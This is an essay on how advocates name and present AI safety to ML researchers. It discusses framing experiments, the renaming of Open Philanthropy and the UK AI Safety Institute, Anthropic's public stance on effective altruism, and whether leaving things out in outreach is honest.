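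Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether using it would help reduce harm. The broad definition explains why a philosopher's paper on power-seeking belongs in the same field as an engineer's method for spotting unusual inputs. They also expect it to reduce more harm, because funders and officials would compare projects on their merits and hear from a wider range of experts.

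The dispute over how to define AI safety is partly about messengers, because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert in it. Timnit Gebru's research on the harms of existing systems would count as AI safety under the broad definition but not under the catastrophic one. An ML researcher who distrusts effective altruists might take "AI safety" more seriously if Gebru were among the people they associated with it.

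The broad definition also makes support for AI safety harder to interpret. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 70% of ML researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from about half in 2016. But the survey's definition included making ML systems easier to understand and policy research on spreading AI's benefits, so a respondent could want much more of both and still find the idea of extinction from AI absurd. People who fear extinction would still need a name for that concern, and researchers could come to dislike the new name as they did the old ones.

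### Does the wording change anyone's mind?

One of Hobbhahn's readers suggested "AGI safety" or "AGI alignment" as a more honest name. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Another preferred "uncontrollable AI". Hobbhahn replied that the term seemed to matter much less than the arguments that came after it.

This was an impression from conversations, where a speaker can quickly correct a misunderstanding. A label probably matters more in a workshop title or an email subject line, because someone who misunderstands it may never get to the arguments.

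The best-known experiment on a label was in 2011, when Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the planet's temperature had been rising, and randomly called this "global warming" or "climate change". Among Republicans, 44% said it was real under the first name and 60% under the second. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% either way. So the name changed answers only in the group that was already more doubtful, which is the effect advocates of a new label for AI risk would hope for.

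Accepting that a problem is real doesn't always lead people to act on it. In 2024 Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten climate terms on more than 5,000 people in 63 countries and found that willingness to act did not differ by term. In AI safety, many of the academics who agreed with Hobbhahn likewise continued their existing research.

In Rethink Priorities' surveys of American adults, effective altruism was roughly as popular with people who knew it as its ideas were with people who had never heard of it, so the name doesn't seem to hurt it much with the public. But very few people knew it, and they probably differed from the rest in other ways. Neither these surveys nor the climate experiments sampled ML researchers.

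A conference could test labels on ML researchers cheaply. Its organizers would invite authors to the same workshop under randomly chosen titles, such as "AI safety" and "ML reliability", and count who signed up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, they would need

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

invitations per title, and ICML had more than 76,000 authors in 2026. Unlike an experiment in which everyone has to read the text, this would show whether a label stops people from looking at all. The organizers would have to describe the program in full under both titles, or the researchers who came for reliability could fairly complain.

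### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the main reason was that the organization no longer worked almost entirely for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It had started funds with many other donors, including one of more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning, but outsiders still saw it as the couple's foundation.

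Outsiders also confused it with better-known organizations. "Open" no longer fitted very well either. When the staff chose the name in 2014, they published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they had since stopped doing so. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", which combines "co", for collaboration, with "efficient".

Coefficient Giving's explanation for its new name doesn't mention effective altruism (EA) or AI safety, and nothing in it supports the suspicion that the organization wanted distance from EA after FTX. The change would also be an odd way to seek that distance, because Coefficient Giving (2025) said in its main announcement that its mission was the same, and it kept EA's principle of choosing causes that are important, neglected and tractable.

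The new name did not end Coefficient Giving's association with effective altruism. Transformer soon described it as perhaps the most prominent funder associated with the movement, and gave both its old and new names. A professor with a Coefficient Giving grant may meet less suspicion from colleagues who have never heard of it, but anyone who looks it up will easily find the old name.

An organization that changes its name also loses whatever goodwill the old name had. Scene Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records a joke about this from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Maimonides praised anonymous giving, the joke went, so surely it also counts to spend $5 billion earning a great reputation and then change your name so that nobody knows who you are. The loss mattered for this organization because its fellowships had once looked good on an ML student's CV.

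### Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism

In March 2025 WIRED asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism (EA). She said she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA wasn't a theme of the organization.

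Readers on an EA forum found this hard to believe. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who had joined Anthropic that January. Her brother Dario was one of the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism.

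Amodei later described her position differently to TIME, and she compared it to sharing some of a political ideology's views without having a political affiliation. The forum user anormative considered this a notable change in *anormative's quick takes*. Another reader thought the position was the same and only the public relations had improved. Several people guessed that the company was protecting itself from association with Sam Bankman-Fried, but Amodei's stated reason was that she didn't identify with the term.

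In her defense, people can donate to the same charities as effective altruists, and even marry one, without joining the movement. An Anthropic employee wrote on the forum that they identified as an effective altruist, that they knew many colleagues who did too, and that the WIRED quotations were misleading on their own. But the employee also sympathized with anyone who has a journalist searching their words for hypocrisy.

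Outsiders still associate Anthropic with effective altruism. Pete Hegseth mocked the company's "effective altruism" in February 2026, almost a year after the WIRED profile. In September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that some of its newly rich staff were effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

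Meanwhile, Anthropic was losing support in AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He objected to what Anthropic builds, so speaking more warmly about effective altruism wouldn't have answered him. None of these critics is an ML researcher judging a paper, and Anthropic's attempt to distance itself from effective altruism may have worked better on people who don't write about the company professionally.

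### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

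Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Although few people would guess it from the word "security", the institute could therefore continue to study loss of control.

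Outsiders drew other conclusions. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said that the institute would now concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the change as a turn toward defense and national security. Both descriptions had some basis, since the government had announced a criminal misuse team and work with the defense ministry's laboratory.

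The new name clears up one of the old confusions, because nobody will expect a security institute to work on fair lending. It does this by giving up the broad meaning that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. The name may also suit ML researchers who already study attacks on models and call that security. But the institute's research has probably mattered more to them than its name, and researchers in Beijing were still citing that research as an inspiration in July 2026.

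### Is it honest to leave things out?

One advocate used to email ML researchers a reading list after talking to them, but rarely included the section on the rationalist community. The advocate added it only if the subject had come up in person and the researcher had reacted well. The advocate explained that AI alignment needed room for people who would rather work in a university or a company, away from the rationalists, and that those who would enjoy LessWrong usually found it on their own once they started looking.

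A LessWrong user then asked whether the advocate feared that mentioning the forum would put researchers off. If so, the user thought, the community should fix its reputation rather than avoid the subject. But the user also thought a poor reputation might keep the forum from being diluted.

The advocate didn't think that shortening the list meant shying away from reality. Choosing a suitable introduction arguably doesn't hide anything, just as a physics teacher doesn't deceive a class by recommending a textbook instead of a favorite forum.

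That seems right for a reading list, which is a recommendation that nobody expects to include everything the sender has read. It is different if a researcher asks where the ideas came from or who is paying, and gets a vague reply. One of Daniela Amodei's critics on the EA Forum wrote that the answers to WIRED had made them less confident that Anthropic would be honest when the stakes are higher.

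Discovery can also cost more than disclosure. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle had mock jurors hear damaging information about a defendant. It did less harm when the defense brought it up first than when the prosecution did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that admitting a link to EA lowers readers' average agreement by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while finding out later that the author concealed it lowers agreement by a full point. Concealment then pays only if fewer than

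0.2 ÷ 1 = 20%

of readers find out. ML researchers are good at using search engines. The sum also leaves out the damage to the next effective altruist who writes to them, whom they may suspect of hiding something too.

A mild label can mislead people about the argument as well as its author. In a debate on an EA forum about whether the movement should try to sound less weird, one participant proposed telling newcomers that AI might be hard to control and that some experts thought it could be really dangerous. Another replied that this would be equally true of a chess robot that broke a child's finger, so a listener who accepted the statement might work on chess robots, which would do little to prevent extinction. The first participant answered that a bare prediction of doom gives a newcomer nothing to assess, so it is better to build up the reasoning in steps. They eventually agreed that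 people should aim to be clear rather than to seem normal.

The reader who had proposed "AGI safety" raised the same objection with Hobbhahn, and thought that misunderstandings would persist if advocates avoided mentioning extinction. Hobbhahn answered that he was only advising them not to start with it. He and a colleague showed a poster to ML doctoral students at two events. Its title was bland, "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", but its text mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than people, so anyone who came over to ask a question could see the subject.
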